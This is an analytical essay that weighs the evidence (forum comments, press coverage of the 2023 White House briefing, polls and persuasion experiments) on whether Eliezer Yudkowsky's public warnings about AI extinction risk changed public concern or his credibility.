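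In another LessWrong discussion, a reader said that reactions to Yudkowsky's public statements showed that he was creating polarization. A second reader asked whether there was a control to compare those reactions with. The first had noticed that opponents often brought up Yudkowsky's statements with apparent anger, but didn't seem to do this with other people who had warned about AI, such as Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Stephen Hawking. The first reader conceded that Yudkowsky was the loudest voice, and the loudest voice would draw the most complaints whatever its tone, but thought the difference was too large for that to explain.

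It might be, but Hinton and the others, like Stuart Russell, also make milder claims, which could explain the difference just as well. The second reader had the opposite impression, that Yudkowsky avoided polarizing statements while Hinton made politically coded ones.

Other reports about outsiders are guesses. In *Culture War Roundup for the week of May 8, 2023*, the listener who called the EconTalk interview a train wreck was "sure" that Yudkowsky had come off as a crank to anyone new to him. That listener already knew of Yudkowsky and was mostly convinced that AI would be catastrophic. The critic of the Fridman interview was also imagining how an average person would have felt. People who know a subject well are often poor judges of what a beginner will find strange, and these two may also have been embarrassed on behalf of a cause they agreed with. Their advice about preparation could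 still be good, since it doesn't depend on their guesses being right.

### Listeners in their own words

The hosts of Bankless, Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, gave the best-known first-hand account. In the introduction to the episode, Adams warned listeners not to play it unless they were ready for an existential crisis. The conversation had left him shaken. He wanted to refute some of what Yudkowsky had said but didn't know enough to disagree, and he appreciated Yudkowsky's honesty as a patient might appreciate a doctor's honesty about a terminal illness.

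Hoffman, who was in the same conversation, said he tends to shrug such things off and go about his life, and he was surprised that it had hit Adams so hard. According to the published description of the Bankless episode, however, the conversation sent both of them into an existential crisis, a claim that also helps advertise the episode.

Yudkowsky shook the hosts, but they and some of their audience still doubted his argument. When the hosts invited him back for a session of questions, Hoffman objected that the argument seemed to rest on technology nobody has yet. Adams read out a listener's complaint that it had a "pretty huge hole", because even in Yudkowsky's own scenario, an AI would need people to do things for it in the physical world. Even so, the hosts and these listeners thought him worth several more questions, and his credibility with them had gone up, at least for a few weeks.

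The hosts might have been just as open to another speaker. A LessWrong user took their openness as a sign that Yudkowsky underestimates ordinary people. Someone replied that earlier books on AI risk had not had this effect, and that the subject had caught the public's attention only in the last six months or so.

The clearest convert is John Sherman. The TIME article persuaded him, and he started a podcast called For Humanity to warn others about the risk. He had made at least 24 episodes when a LessWrong user wrote about him. Producing a podcast takes far more effort than voting for a comment, so his conversion was more than a passing mood. But LessWrong users heard about him because of the podcast. They wouldn't have heard about readers who were persuaded but did nothing, or who dismissed the whole subject as nonsense, so we can't estimate from his case how large either group was.

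Some people reported becoming less convinced. Under a transcript of the Bankless questions, a LessWrong reader wrote that the more they heard Yudkowsky discuss AI, the more they believed he was wrong. They found the hosts' objections reasonable and thought he kept treating possibilities as certainties, for example by assuming that a superintelligent machine could quickly build factories for microscopic robots. This reader was a fan of his other work and did not complain about his tone. Hearing the argument at length put them off, and a more polished speaker would have had to make the same argument.

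Several users of The Motte sounded repelled too, but their reactions are hard to trace to a cause. One was "fully tired of AI doomerism", which hadn't convinced them of anything. That user had skipped the EconTalk episode, and suspected Yudkowsky of being an anonymous crank on a martial arts forum. Another had recently stopped taking AI doomers seriously because, unlike astronomers asking for money to track asteroids, they wouldn't describe specific risks that anyone could check. That is a loss of credibility, and the timing fits, but the user blamed the whole group rather than the interview. A third user thought that people put up with a weak argument only because Yudkowsky seems so smart, which would mean that his manner was helping him.

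People who heard the same interview disagreed even about whether Yudkowsky had prepared for it. The EA Forum copy of *Please Be Serious* eventually drew a comment from someone who thought he did poorly on Ezra Klein's show. He "clearly hadn't prepared", the commenter wrote, and was defensive and incredulous at times. One of the LessWrong readers who admired the interview had credited it to media preparation. Both were inferring how much he had prepared from how well they thought he did.

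Most of these accounts are harder to interpret because they come from people who already knew the subject. The person who posted the Patel interview to the EA Forum said it had taught them Yudkowsky's views more efficiently than his essays had, but they had already read the essays. Many regular readers had made up their minds about AI years earlier, so an interview, good or bad, was unlikely to change their views. Both sides claimed to be worried about people new to the subject, but such people wrote very few of the comments that either side quoted.

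### The r/samharris poll

The largest sample in the dispute comes from a poll on r/samharris, a Reddit forum for followers of Sam Harris. In *Please Be Serious*, Oliver Kuperman reports that 571 people answered a question about whether to take Yudkowsky seriously, and 300 of them (52.5 percent) chose "No". A commenter who thought Yudkowsky was doing great work said that getting 45 percent to take him seriously seemed like a good achievement, given how surprising and alarming his conclusion is.

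The two figures don't quite add up. If 45 percent, or about 257 people, chose "Yes", about 14 people are unaccounted for. The poll may have had a third option, or the commenter may have been rounding. Kuperman doesn't quote the question or list the options, and says only that the poll came before much of the media scrutiny of Yudkowsky. A poll taken before February 2023 can't show what the podcasts and the TIME article did to his reputation, and a later one can't show a change without an earlier poll to compare it with.

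Kuperman thought the achievement less impressive, because the poll measured whether people took Yudkowsky seriously, not whether they agreed with him. Kuperman takes the Christian philosopher William Lane Craig fairly seriously, for example, but rejects his arguments for God, and assumed other people make the same distinction. Kuperman then called the poll the best evidence available on whether Yudkowsky is persuasive to a general audience. But if people can take a speaker seriously without agreeing with him, the poll doesn't measure persuasion.

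Even if the 571 voters in Kuperman's poll were a random sample of some larger group, the margin of error at the 95 percent level would be 1.96 × √(0.525 × 0.475 / 571), or about 4 percentage points. The share answering "No" in the larger group would then be between about 48 and 57 percent, so it might not be a majority.

But the voters were not a random sample, and the 4-point margin of error doesn't account for who chose to answer. People with a low opinion of Yudkowsky may be more likely to answer a poll about him. A forum might have 6,000 active members, of whom 2,400, or 40 percent, don't take him seriously. If one in six of those 2,400 votes "No" and one in ten of the other 3,600 votes "Yes", the poll gets 400 "No" votes and 360 "Yes" votes. It then shows 52.6 percent against him, almost exactly Kuperman's result, even though 60 percent of the forum takes him seriously. If his fans were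 more likely to vote, the poll would overstate his support. A hundred times as many votes would shrink the margin of error to 0.4 points but wouldn't reduce this distortion.

The forum's members also aren't a general audience. Harris interviewed Yudkowsky in 2018 and has warned about AI himself, so many of them had probably formed opinions about both Yudkowsky and AI long before the poll. Some of those who answered "No" may still have been worried about AI, as Kuperman is.

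## Press coverage as evidence

News coverage is in some ways better evidence than comments or friends' reactions, because anyone can look it up and researchers can count it. But it shows what journalists found newsworthy, and only surveys can measure what readers believed afterwards. Defenders of the 2023 appearances were encouraged when extinction came up at the White House a day after the TIME article, and again when major newspapers reported it soberly two months later. Critics could point to the laughter at the White House. Reporters seem to have mentioned AI risk more often in 2023 and treated it more seriously, but largely without quoting Yudkowsky more.

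### The White House briefing

On 30 March 2023, Peter Doocy of Fox News questioned Karine Jean-Pierre, the White House press secretary, about AI, starting with the pause letter. According to the White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), he told her that a thousand of the world's smartest people wanted the government to regulate AI, and asked if it would. She said the administration had addressed many of the letter's concerns in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles from the previous October, and that a "comprehensive process" was under way. The transcript records no laughter up to this point.

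Doocy then quoted Yudkowsky without naming him, saying that an expert from MIRI was warning that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die". He asked Jean-Pierre whether she agreed that this did not sound good. She laughed along with the room and told Doocy that his delivery was "quite something". "It sounds crazy. But is it?" he asked. She mentioned the comprehensive process again. He asked if President Biden was worried that AI could become self-aware, and she said the administration was taking the matter very seriously but also teased him for being so dramatic. Doocy asked what could be more dramatic than everyone on Earth dying, and the room laughed again. The next reporter apologized for raising "a little more serious topic" and wanted to return to Evan Gershkovich, the American journalist whom Russia had just detained.

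Some of the laughter was for Doocy, who had followed a prediction of human extinction with a comic understatement. People in the room were also in a light mood because another reporter had just asked whether Biden would attend a baseball game, after conceding that this was not a life-or-death question. But they also laughed when Doocy repeated the prediction itself, so they evidently found it funny, though we can't infer from this how likely they thought it was.

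The exchange is also rare evidence of what would have happened without Yudkowsky. Doocy had already asked about the letter, so AI would have come up that day anyway, and Jean-Pierre would have given much the same answer. Without Yudkowsky's article, though, the exchange would not have included the word "die" or the joke.

In the EA Forum thread *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one commenter was excited that the article had reached the White House but thought the clip resembled *Don't Look Up*, a 2021 film in which politicians and television hosts make light of an approaching comet. The commenter hoped people would heed the warning this time. Greg_Colbourn thought things were going at least a bit better than Yudkowsky had expected a month earlier, and Rob Bensinger agreed. The forum user who had urged people in the field to accept every interview was more enthusiastic. This user considered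 the answer serious, if vague, and thought the president had now probably heard of AI safety. The comparison with the film lasted, and years later Shapira's podcast episode *I Challenged Don't Look Up's Screenwriter* still linked to the clip.

Journalists made very different stories out of the same few minutes:

- Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room With Grilling* played it as comedy about a "robot apocalypse".
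- Asher (2023), in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means*, put the laughter in the headline of a story for the Independent, but went on to explain the pause letter and MIRI's history without mockery.
- Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* named Yudkowsky, quoted his article at some length, and reported that the National Security Council had not commented after more than 24 hours. The story also quoted a Republican and a Democratic senator on how Congress might oversee AI.
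- Krueger (2023), in *Facing AI extinction*, a comment piece in New Scientist three weeks later, opened with Jean-Pierre's laughter and replied that worrying about everyone dying was, unfortunately, not crazy.

Krueger, an AI researcher, responded to the laughter by defending the worry in a science magazine, which suggests that ridicule doesn't only harm a cause. Asher's story gives the critics more support. Its readers couldn't have held the prediction or the hat against Yudkowsky personally, because it never named him. But it referred to "the letter from the institute" when MIRI was the only institute it had mentioned, so a reader could easily have thought that MIRI had written the pause letter. A reader who made that mistake and found the prediction ridiculous might have thought less of the more moderate people behind the letter.

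Extinction came up again two months later, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement on 30 May saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The next day a reporter asked John Kirby, a spokesman for the National Security Council, whether the council took the warning seriously. Kirby's reply ended with "So, yes, we're taking this extremely seriously", and the White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), marks no laughter. Zvi Mowshowitz was delighted, writing in *AI #14* that this time "no one laughed" and praising CNN and the New York Times for focusing on extinction.

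The contrast is real, but differences other than a change in attitudes could partly explain it. Kirby's questioner asked a plain question, without joking. The warning came from a large group that included the heads of leading AI companies, and it didn't say everyone would die. The official answers differed less than the mood did, because Jean-Pierre had also said the administration was taking the subject very seriously.

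### How often and how seriously

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) provides the most useful count of how often the press presented AI as dangerous. It covers 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, published by 18 of the most visited English-language news sites in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. The researchers used software to label each sentence about AI with "frames", which are standard types of situation such as a warning or a statement, and to identify the people and things involved. These labels gave them more specific information than whether the tone was gloomy.

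Coverage of AI rose tenfold, and the share of articles with a danger frame rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. Most of the increase in alarming articles therefore came from the growth in coverage of AI generally. If a site had published 100 articles on AI before ChatGPT, about 38 would have presented it as dangerous. If it had published 1,000 afterwards, there would have been 377 such articles at the old share and 448 at the new one. The total would have risen about twelvefold, and only a small part of that rise would have come from the higher share.

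These frames cover every kind of danger. Ryazanov and colleagues illustrate the warning frame, which roughly tripled, with a sentence about artists who warn against AI-generated images. They left out paywalled sites, including the New York Times, and their data end on 31 May 2023, a day after the extinction statement. They do report a shift in the kinds of threat writers described, and more attention to experts and political leaders.

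*Setting the AI Agenda (2024)* separates long-term risks from short-term ones in Swedish articles. Coders classified an article as long-term if, for example, it accused AI companies of playing "Russian roulette" with humanity. After ChatGPT's release, articles about short-term risks increased sharply, while those about long-term risks rose more modestly. Most articles made no central argument about any kind of risk. Sweden is a small market far from Yudkowsky's main audience, but the result suggests that we shouldn't assume every rise in worried coverage is a rise in coverage of extinction.

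Individual articles show the change in seriousness more clearly. *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (Nerlich, 2023) traces it in the British press, where the Financial Times covered the pause letter on 1 April and ran an article called "The dangerous race to God-like AI" two weeks later. The Independent reported Geoffrey Hinton's warnings on 2 May. When the extinction statement came out on 30 May, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported it soberly in the New York Times, noting more than 350 signatories from the AI field. The Associated Press article *Artificial intelligence threatens extinction, experts say in new warning* (2023) was just as straightforward. On 8 June many British papers reported a warning from an adviser to the prime minister that AI could be powerful enough to kill many people within two years.

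Silly reports continued to appear alongside sober ones. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, a critique of the coverage, mentions a headline about "Evil Superhuman AI Robots" rising up "Like the Terminator!" and describes TIME's June cover, which announced "The End of Humanity" and highlighted the letters "AI" in the last word. Such a cover presents the danger as important, but a skeptical reader might take it for sensationalism.

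Extinction didn't become the main focus of AI coverage, either. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes research on three newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. The researchers found fascination with systems like ChatGPT, but also tension and uncertainty about where the technology was heading. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) found that three leading American dailies took a cautious tone and paid more attention to everyday uses and current effects than to speculative futures.

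### Whether reporters quoted Yudkowsky

Nerlich looked at about 200 British newspaper articles that mentioned both AI and existential risk, the earliest from 2007. Her account of the main figures includes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the astronomer Martin Rees, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and, from 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Sam Altman. Yudkowsky doesn't appear in it. Her search would have missed any article that quoted him on everyone dying but didn't use the phrase "existential risk", and American coverage may have differed. Still, someone could apparently have read a good deal about the subject in the British press without coming across him.

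The reports on the extinction statement also led with people other than Yudkowsky. The Associated Press named Altman and Hinton. *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*, a June 2023 article by Heaven, began with a list that ran from Hinton and his fellow pioneer Yoshua Bengio to a California congressman and a former president of Estonia. Reporters have long relied on a few prominent names. Ryazanov and colleagues cite earlier research that found the ten most cited AI scholars received 70 percent of the space the American and British press gave to such experts. Once Hinton was available, editors who wanted a worried scientist had less need of Yudkowsky, who has no degree.

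If newspapers rarely mentioned Yudkowsky, he can't have done much to make their readers associate AI risk with him, which is what his critics feared. It is also harder for his defenders to credit him with the coverage. Freethink argues that the rationality and effective altruism communities shaped the discussion of AI risk and that reporters overlooked this. If so, his defenders could still say that he influenced many articles that never named him, but that influence would mostly come from his earlier writing, not the 2023 appearances.

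When reporters did write about him that spring, they could be quite respectful. Doocy called him an expert, Fox News described him as a decision theorist, and Comic Sands ran the headline *AI Expert Warns Musk-Signed Letter Calling For 'Pause' Isn't Enough*. A forum reader might wince at the airstrikes in his TIME article, but a short news story could present him as one more specialist who thought the pause letter too weak. Such labels lend credibility, but they don't show that the reporters had assessed his argument, or even that they knew how far his views were from those of most other experts.

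### What caused the change

Anyone who credits Yudkowsky with the change in coverage, or blames him for its tone, has to separate the effects of his appearances from those of other events at the time.

| Date | Other events | Yudkowsky's appearances |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft unveils its Bing chatbot | |
| 20 February | | Bankless |
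| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | |
| 29 March | News breaks of the pause letter | TIME article |
| 30 March | | Fridman interview |
| 6 April | | Patel interview |
| 18 April | | TED talk, released in July |
| 1 May | Hinton's departure from Google becomes public | |
| 8 May | | EconTalk |
| 30 May | The extinction statement | |

Between the Bing announcement and the extinction statement, consecutive entries are at most 22 days apart. Comparing coverage before and after Bankless makes it hard to isolate the interview's effect, because the earlier period includes the first reactions to Bing and the later one soon includes GPT-4. The problem is worst for the TIME article, which appeared less than a day after the first reports of the pause letter.

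Suppose a newspaper printed 20 articles about extinction from AI in the four weeks before 29 March and 60 in the four weeks after. The letter might account for 30 of the 40 additional articles, Yudkowsky for five, and growing interest in AI for the other five. Or Yudkowsky might account for 30 and the letter for five. The total would be the same in both cases, so a more careful count wouldn't show which was true. We would also need to know how fast coverage would have grown without either of them, and it was already growing quickly after ChatGPT.

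The causes weren't independent, either, since any coverage of Yudkowsky's article depended partly on the letter it answered. Nerlich's history shows that the idea of AI causing human extinction was already familiar. By 2015 British newspapers had reported Hawking's warning that AI "could spell the end of the human race" and Musk's description of it as our biggest existential threat. A defender could still argue that Yudkowsky prepared the way for the May statement by getting the word "extinction" into a major magazine first, and the order of events fits, but this earlier coverage weakens the argument. People who ran AI companies also supported the statement, which was news in itself.

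A better method is to look for coverage that used something only Yudkowsky had supplied. The second half of Doocy's questioning counts because he quoted the article, and so do the news stories about that exchange. Krueger's opening also counts, though indirectly. The reports on the May statement don't, because reporters had the statement and hundreds of signatories to write about. This method will miss reporters who became interested in the subject after hearing him on a podcast but didn't say so, but it can at least credit him with specific articles. Those articles range from Fox News's serious treatment of him to Mediaite's story about a robot apocalypse.

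### Coverage of the 2025 book

Yudkowsky was much harder to leave out in 2025, when he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A press profile that Currier reposted on a copyright blog called him "Silicon Valley's version of a doomsday preacher". The phrase makes him an oddity, but the profile also gave readers a fair idea of what he wanted. It explained that the book was a popular version of the case he and Soares had been making to people in AI for years. Asked about the benefits that a halt would delay, he said that AI could make a great tutor and help to discover drugs, but that this wasn't worth exterminating all life on Earth.

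Cade Metz, a New York Times reporter, was more interested in Yudkowsky as the founder of a subculture. Metz was writing a book about how the community around LessWrong had influenced the people behind DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Zack M. Davis, a longtime member of that community, published some of his 2025 correspondence and conversations with Metz. Metz was amazed that Yudkowsky had decided, about twenty years earlier, to gather people who would take the dangers of advanced AI seriously, and had succeeded. Davis objected that Metz kept comparing the community's beliefs to a religion. He wrote that many members had simply found the arguments convincing as a description of the world, and put AI in the same category as global warming or an asteroid strike. Metz replied that Davis had explained this well and that he wanted to explain it to others, but that other people's positions deserved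 a hearing too.

Davis accepted that the sociology of Silicon Valley was a legitimate subject for a reporter. It would be hard to explain why people who feared AI founded companies to build it without discussing Yudkowsky, who alarmed many of them. But readers who learn why a group believes something may feel excused from asking whether it is true, which is a danger for Yudkowsky's cause. That October, Michael Vassar, who once ran MIRI under its earlier name, complained to Metz that news about the book covered only the fact that someone had advertised it beside a San Francisco highway, and not its contents.

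That was too harsh, at least for writers who already followed AI. Gary Marcus, who had spoken in the same TED session as Yudkowsky, called Yudkowsky and Soares's book deeply flawed but also listed points of agreement, including that nobody has solved the alignment problem and that governments should be more concerned. He rejected the claims that any AI smarter than us would inevitably try to eliminate us and that nothing could then stop it. Among journalists, Kelsey Piper found the first half of the book weakly written, while Timothy Lee, who doubted its central arguments, thought it surprisingly well written and liked the early chapters best.

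Marcus, Piper and Lee wrote about the book, the profile covered both Yudkowsky and his argument, and Metz concentrated on the movement Yudkowsky had founded. Nobody seems to have properly counted how often reporters dwelt on Yudkowsky himself, and five writers are too few to show how common this was. Forum users probably also paid more attention to reviews that discussed the argument than to ones they thought didn't deserve a reply, so they would remember the coverage as more thoughtful than it was. The two writers who gave the most space to Yudkowsky's role or personality were writing for a general audience and couldn't assume that their readers had heard of him.

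## What surveys and experiments can show

Comment threads and friends' reports suffer from selection bias partly because nobody chose the listeners in advance. A researcher can instead choose people first, show them an article or clip, and record what they all think, including those who would never have posted a comment.

In the spring of 2023, a LessWrong commenter replying to the post about public scares listed nine people who had already warned the public about AI, including Stephen Hawking and Yudkowsky. The commenter thought it sensible to start by measuring how well they had done. The commenter's group, the Existential Risk Observatory, had already run one such study and was about to publish another, which tested the TIME article.

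### The Existential Risk Observatory's studies

The first study took place in December 2022, before any of Yudkowsky's appearances. In it, 500 American and Dutch adults each saw one of ten articles or videos, with 50 people per item (Otto 2023, *Paper Summary*). The items included a CNN report on Hawking and a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie, but nothing by Yudkowsky. Before and after seeing the item, participants named three events that could cause human extinction in the next century and estimated the chance that AI would do it. On average, 40 percent became more aware, meaning that they ranked AI higher or named it for the first time, and the mean estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent.

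The CNN report did especially well, and readers disagreed about why. Geoffrey Miller thought Hawking's reputation as a genius might explain it. Jakub Kraus answered that a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had not done especially well, and that most of the CNN video was an interview with the author James Barrat, whom Kraus considered an excellent speaker. It is impossible to tell from the study who was right, because the items differed in speaker, argument, length and outlet all at once.

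Vasco Grilo noticed a flaw that matters more for Yudkowsky's case. The study put people whose estimates fell in the same "no effect" category as people whose estimates stayed the same. A video that raised the estimates of 20 of its 50 viewers and lowered those of 15 would get the same score as one that raised 20 and lowered none. Otto replied that the full paper also reported average changes, which would reveal that kind of backlash.

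For the second study, in April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory recruited 350 Americans and tested seven items, again showing each to 50 people. It added a question about how concerned people were, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Item | Became more aware | Rise in mean estimate of extinction (points) | Rise in concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's TIME article | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
| Stuart Russell on CNN | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
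| Gary Marcus on CNBC | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| The Economist, "How to stop AI going rogue" | 52% | about 8 | 1.5 |
| Barten and Yampolskiy in TIME | between 30 and 48% | about 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News article on Hinton | about 30% | about 4 | 0.9 |
| Fox News video on the White House | about 30% | about 8 | 0.7 |

Yudkowsky's article produced the largest rise in the estimated chance of extinction and came close to the top on the other two measures. The averages show no sign that it repelled many of its 50 readers. The Observatory had no obvious reason to favor Yudkowsky. The commenter who proposed the surveys had written the other TIME article with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and it did worse than Yudkowsky's.

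The Fox News video has the same title as the network's story about the White House briefing, so it probably showed the exchange in which reporters laughed at Yudkowsky's prediction. People who watched it still became somewhat more worried, though less than most of the others.

In a second post on the study, the Existential Risk Observatory reported that the share of participants who wanted AI laboratories to pause for six months rose from 24 to 39 percent on average. The share who wanted the government to impose a pause if the laboratories didn't do so themselves rose from 22 to 35 percent. Support was highest among people who had watched Marcus or Russell. Yudkowsky's readers tied with Russell's viewers for the largest increase in how likely they were to vote in a referendum on a pause, but participants weren't asked which way they would vote. They also weren't asked about an indefinite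 halt or airstrikes.

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the article from the effect of taking the survey. Participants answered a question about AI and extinction, read an article about AI, and then had to name events that could cause extinction. AI would come to mind easily even if the article hadn't convinced them, and some may have guessed which answer the researchers hoped for. A control group that read about something else would show how much the answers rise anyway. If the control group's mean estimate rose by 5 points, Yudkowsky's article would account for only 6 points of the 11-point rise among its readers, and the rise among readers of Barten and Yampolskiy's article would be slightly smaller than the control group's.

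Everyone took much the same survey, so comparing one item with another avoids some of this problem. But the comparison is valid only if the groups were alike to begin with, and the Observatory ran a separate survey for each item without mentioning random assignment. The groups were also small. With 50 people in each, the margin of error on the difference between two shares such as 48 and 30 percent is about 19 points (1.96 × √(0.48 × 0.52 / 50 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 50)), so the gap between Yudkowsky's article and the Fox News items could be due to chance. The 7-point gap between the mean estimates for the two TIME articles could be too. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error on that difference would be about 8 points.

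When Peter Wildeford asked in a comment about sample size, the Observatory replied that a small sample is plenty for detecting a jump in awareness from 5 to 50 percent, but far too small for detecting a difference of one point. That is a fair defense of its main finding, that people who read about the danger name it more often afterwards, but it doesn't support a ranking of speakers. Wildeford also warned that people recruited through Prolific, the survey platform the Observatory used, tend to be liberal and educated, and that 74 percent of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

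The study also measured worry, not credibility. The Observatory asked people whether they trusted the news outlet, and more than 80 percent had some trust in TIME, but it did not ask what they thought of Yudkowsky or of others who warn about AI. A reader could raise an estimate by 11 points and still think the author is a fanatic. The result does count against one version of the critics' claim, that the article would strike ordinary readers as so extreme that they would take the danger less seriously.

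### Later experiments on messages and speakers

Researchers have since tested AI warnings on larger samples, but they have mostly compared topics rather than speakers. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. In each of 15 questions, participants chose the most and least compelling of four messages, drawn from a set of 18 on six themes. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked existential risk fourth of the six themes.

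This method ranks messages against each other and doesn't measure whether any of them changes minds. Someone who finds all six themes alarming still has to pick a least compelling one. But the result is hard to dismiss because it agrees with the 2026 British trial, in which messages about extinction mobilized people least. Both suggest that Yudkowsky chose a difficult subject for a mass campaign, and that a more charming speaker would have had the same difficulty with it. Trippenbach and colleagues think that a message as bold as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" sets off people's defenses against thinking about death, though they did not test that explanation.

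A study at Harvard came closer to testing Yudkowsky's argument with a different speaker. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, whom Oliver Kuperman had proposed as a better spokesman, gave a short talk there on the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He then answered objections from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and questions from the audience. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared survey answers from the same 89 people before and after the event. Their mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 35 who changed their estimate, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

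Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. Yudkowsky's defenders would hope for the first result among the public, and his critics would expect the second among experts, but ten experts is a very small sample. The study had no control group, and one of its two authors had given the talk. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI killing everyone, and already put the chance of that at about half. Another 40 people took the first survey but not the second, and they would include anyone who left early because they disliked the talk.

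In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to read a passage by Stuart Russell, by the computer scientist Bill Joy or by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had written a vivid account of the near future. A control group read a WIRED article on AI that didn't mention extinction. The experts liked Russell's passage best, but Field found no significant difference in how much the readings changed their views.

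The sample was again too small to settle much. Of the 111 experts who took part, 87 got past the reading, or about 22 per passage. Comparing the final answers of groups that size would reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on the five-point scale, which is a lot to expect from a few minutes' reading. Field's other results help explain why experts found Yudkowsky hard to follow. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and a general audience is unlikely to know more. A LessWrong listener thought Yudkowsky should have explained this idea better to Fridman's audience.

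None of these later studies put Yudkowsky in front of one group and another advocate in front of a comparable one.

### Public concern from 2022 to 2026

Opinion polls reach far more people, and two have each repeated a question over several years. YouGov asks Americans how concerned they are, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The Observatory asks about 300 Americans in each survey to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, and counts how many mention AI unprompted.

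| Date | YouGov: very or somewhat concerned | Observatory: named AI unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | | 7% |
| April 2023 | 46% | 12% |
| November 2023 | 43% | |
| April 2024 | | 15% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | |
| March 2025 | 37% | |
| June 2025 | 43% | |
| December 2025 | | 24% |
| Later in 2026 | | 34% |

The April 2023 figure comes from a YouGov (2023) survey of 20,810 adults on April 3. Slightly fewer people were concerned when YouGov repeated the question that November, and MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives the low point a year later. YouGov found that concern had recovered by mid-2025. The unprompted figures come from the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, which describes its method as rough and tentatively attributes the latest jump to faster progress in AI and news of rogue AI systems.

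The number of people who thought of AI unprompted rose slightly between 2023 and 2024, while the number who said they were concerned fell. The fall is consistent with Brian Tomasik's fear that people would lose interest if nothing terrible happened for a while, but also with the usual fading of a news story. Neither series has a clean baseline from just before Yudkowsky's interviews. YouGov's first poll came five days after the TIME article and the first reports of the pause letter. The Observatory has a figure from December 2022, but Bing, GPT-4, the letter and most of his appearances all came between that figure and the next.

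Comparing polls with different wording can make the rise in concern look much bigger. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on 30 September that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". YouGov's 2023 figure was 27 points lower, at 46 percent, but its question was about AI ending the human race, and it is easier to worry about a potential threat to survival. A closer match from 2023 is the YouGov poll of voters in WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a radio station's news report, in which 75 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten humanity's existence. That comparison shows no rise, although believing in a threat isn't the same as being concerned about it.

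Other wordings give much lower numbers. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken around the start of June. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. YouGov (2026) concluded from a poll from the same week that most Americans don't see AI as an existential threat.

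The polls do show a political divide that was absent in 2023. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned then, compared with 61 and 44 percent in September 2026. Critics had warned that Yudkowsky would polarize the subject, and this 17-point gap is the beginning of what they feared. But the gap opened years after his appearances, and it opened because liberals became more worried while conservatives' concern barely changed.

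None of this shows whether Yudkowsky helped. Suppose 30 percent of Americans were concerned before February 2023 and 46 percent were in April. If 42 percent would have been concerned without him, he added four points. If 50 percent would have been, because a calmer public discussion would have persuaded more people, he lowered concern by four points even though it rose by 16 overall. If 46 percent would have been, he made no difference. The poll result is the same in all three cases, and choosing between them would require knowing how many people would have been concerned without him. A person can also become more worried about AI because of what a chatbot did and still think less of the people who warned about AI.

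### An experiment that could have answered part of the question

Nobody can observe that country, but a researcher could have approximated it on a small scale with an experiment. In early 2023, when few people had heard of Yudkowsky, the researcher could have randomly assigned volunteers to watch twenty minutes of his Fridman interview, twenty minutes of another advocate such as Stuart Russell or Erik Hoel, or an unrelated clip. Random assignment would make the groups differ only in the clip they watched, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups get larger.

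The group given the unrelated clip serves as the control. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) used this kind of control, comparing how much people's views changed after a persuasive conversation and after a neutral chat on a nonpolitical topic. Comparing Yudkowsky's group with the control group would show whether he did better than no advocate at all, and comparing it with the other advocate's group would show whether someone else would have done better. A fourth group could hear an actor deliver Yudkowsky's words more calmly, which would separate the effect of his delivery from that of his argument.

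The main question should be about credibility, for example whether people who warn of extinction from AI are worth listening to. The researcher would ask it after the clip and again some weeks later, because first impressions fade. Otto cites earlier research in which such effects shrank by about half. If a clip moved opinion by six points on the day, perhaps three would remain.

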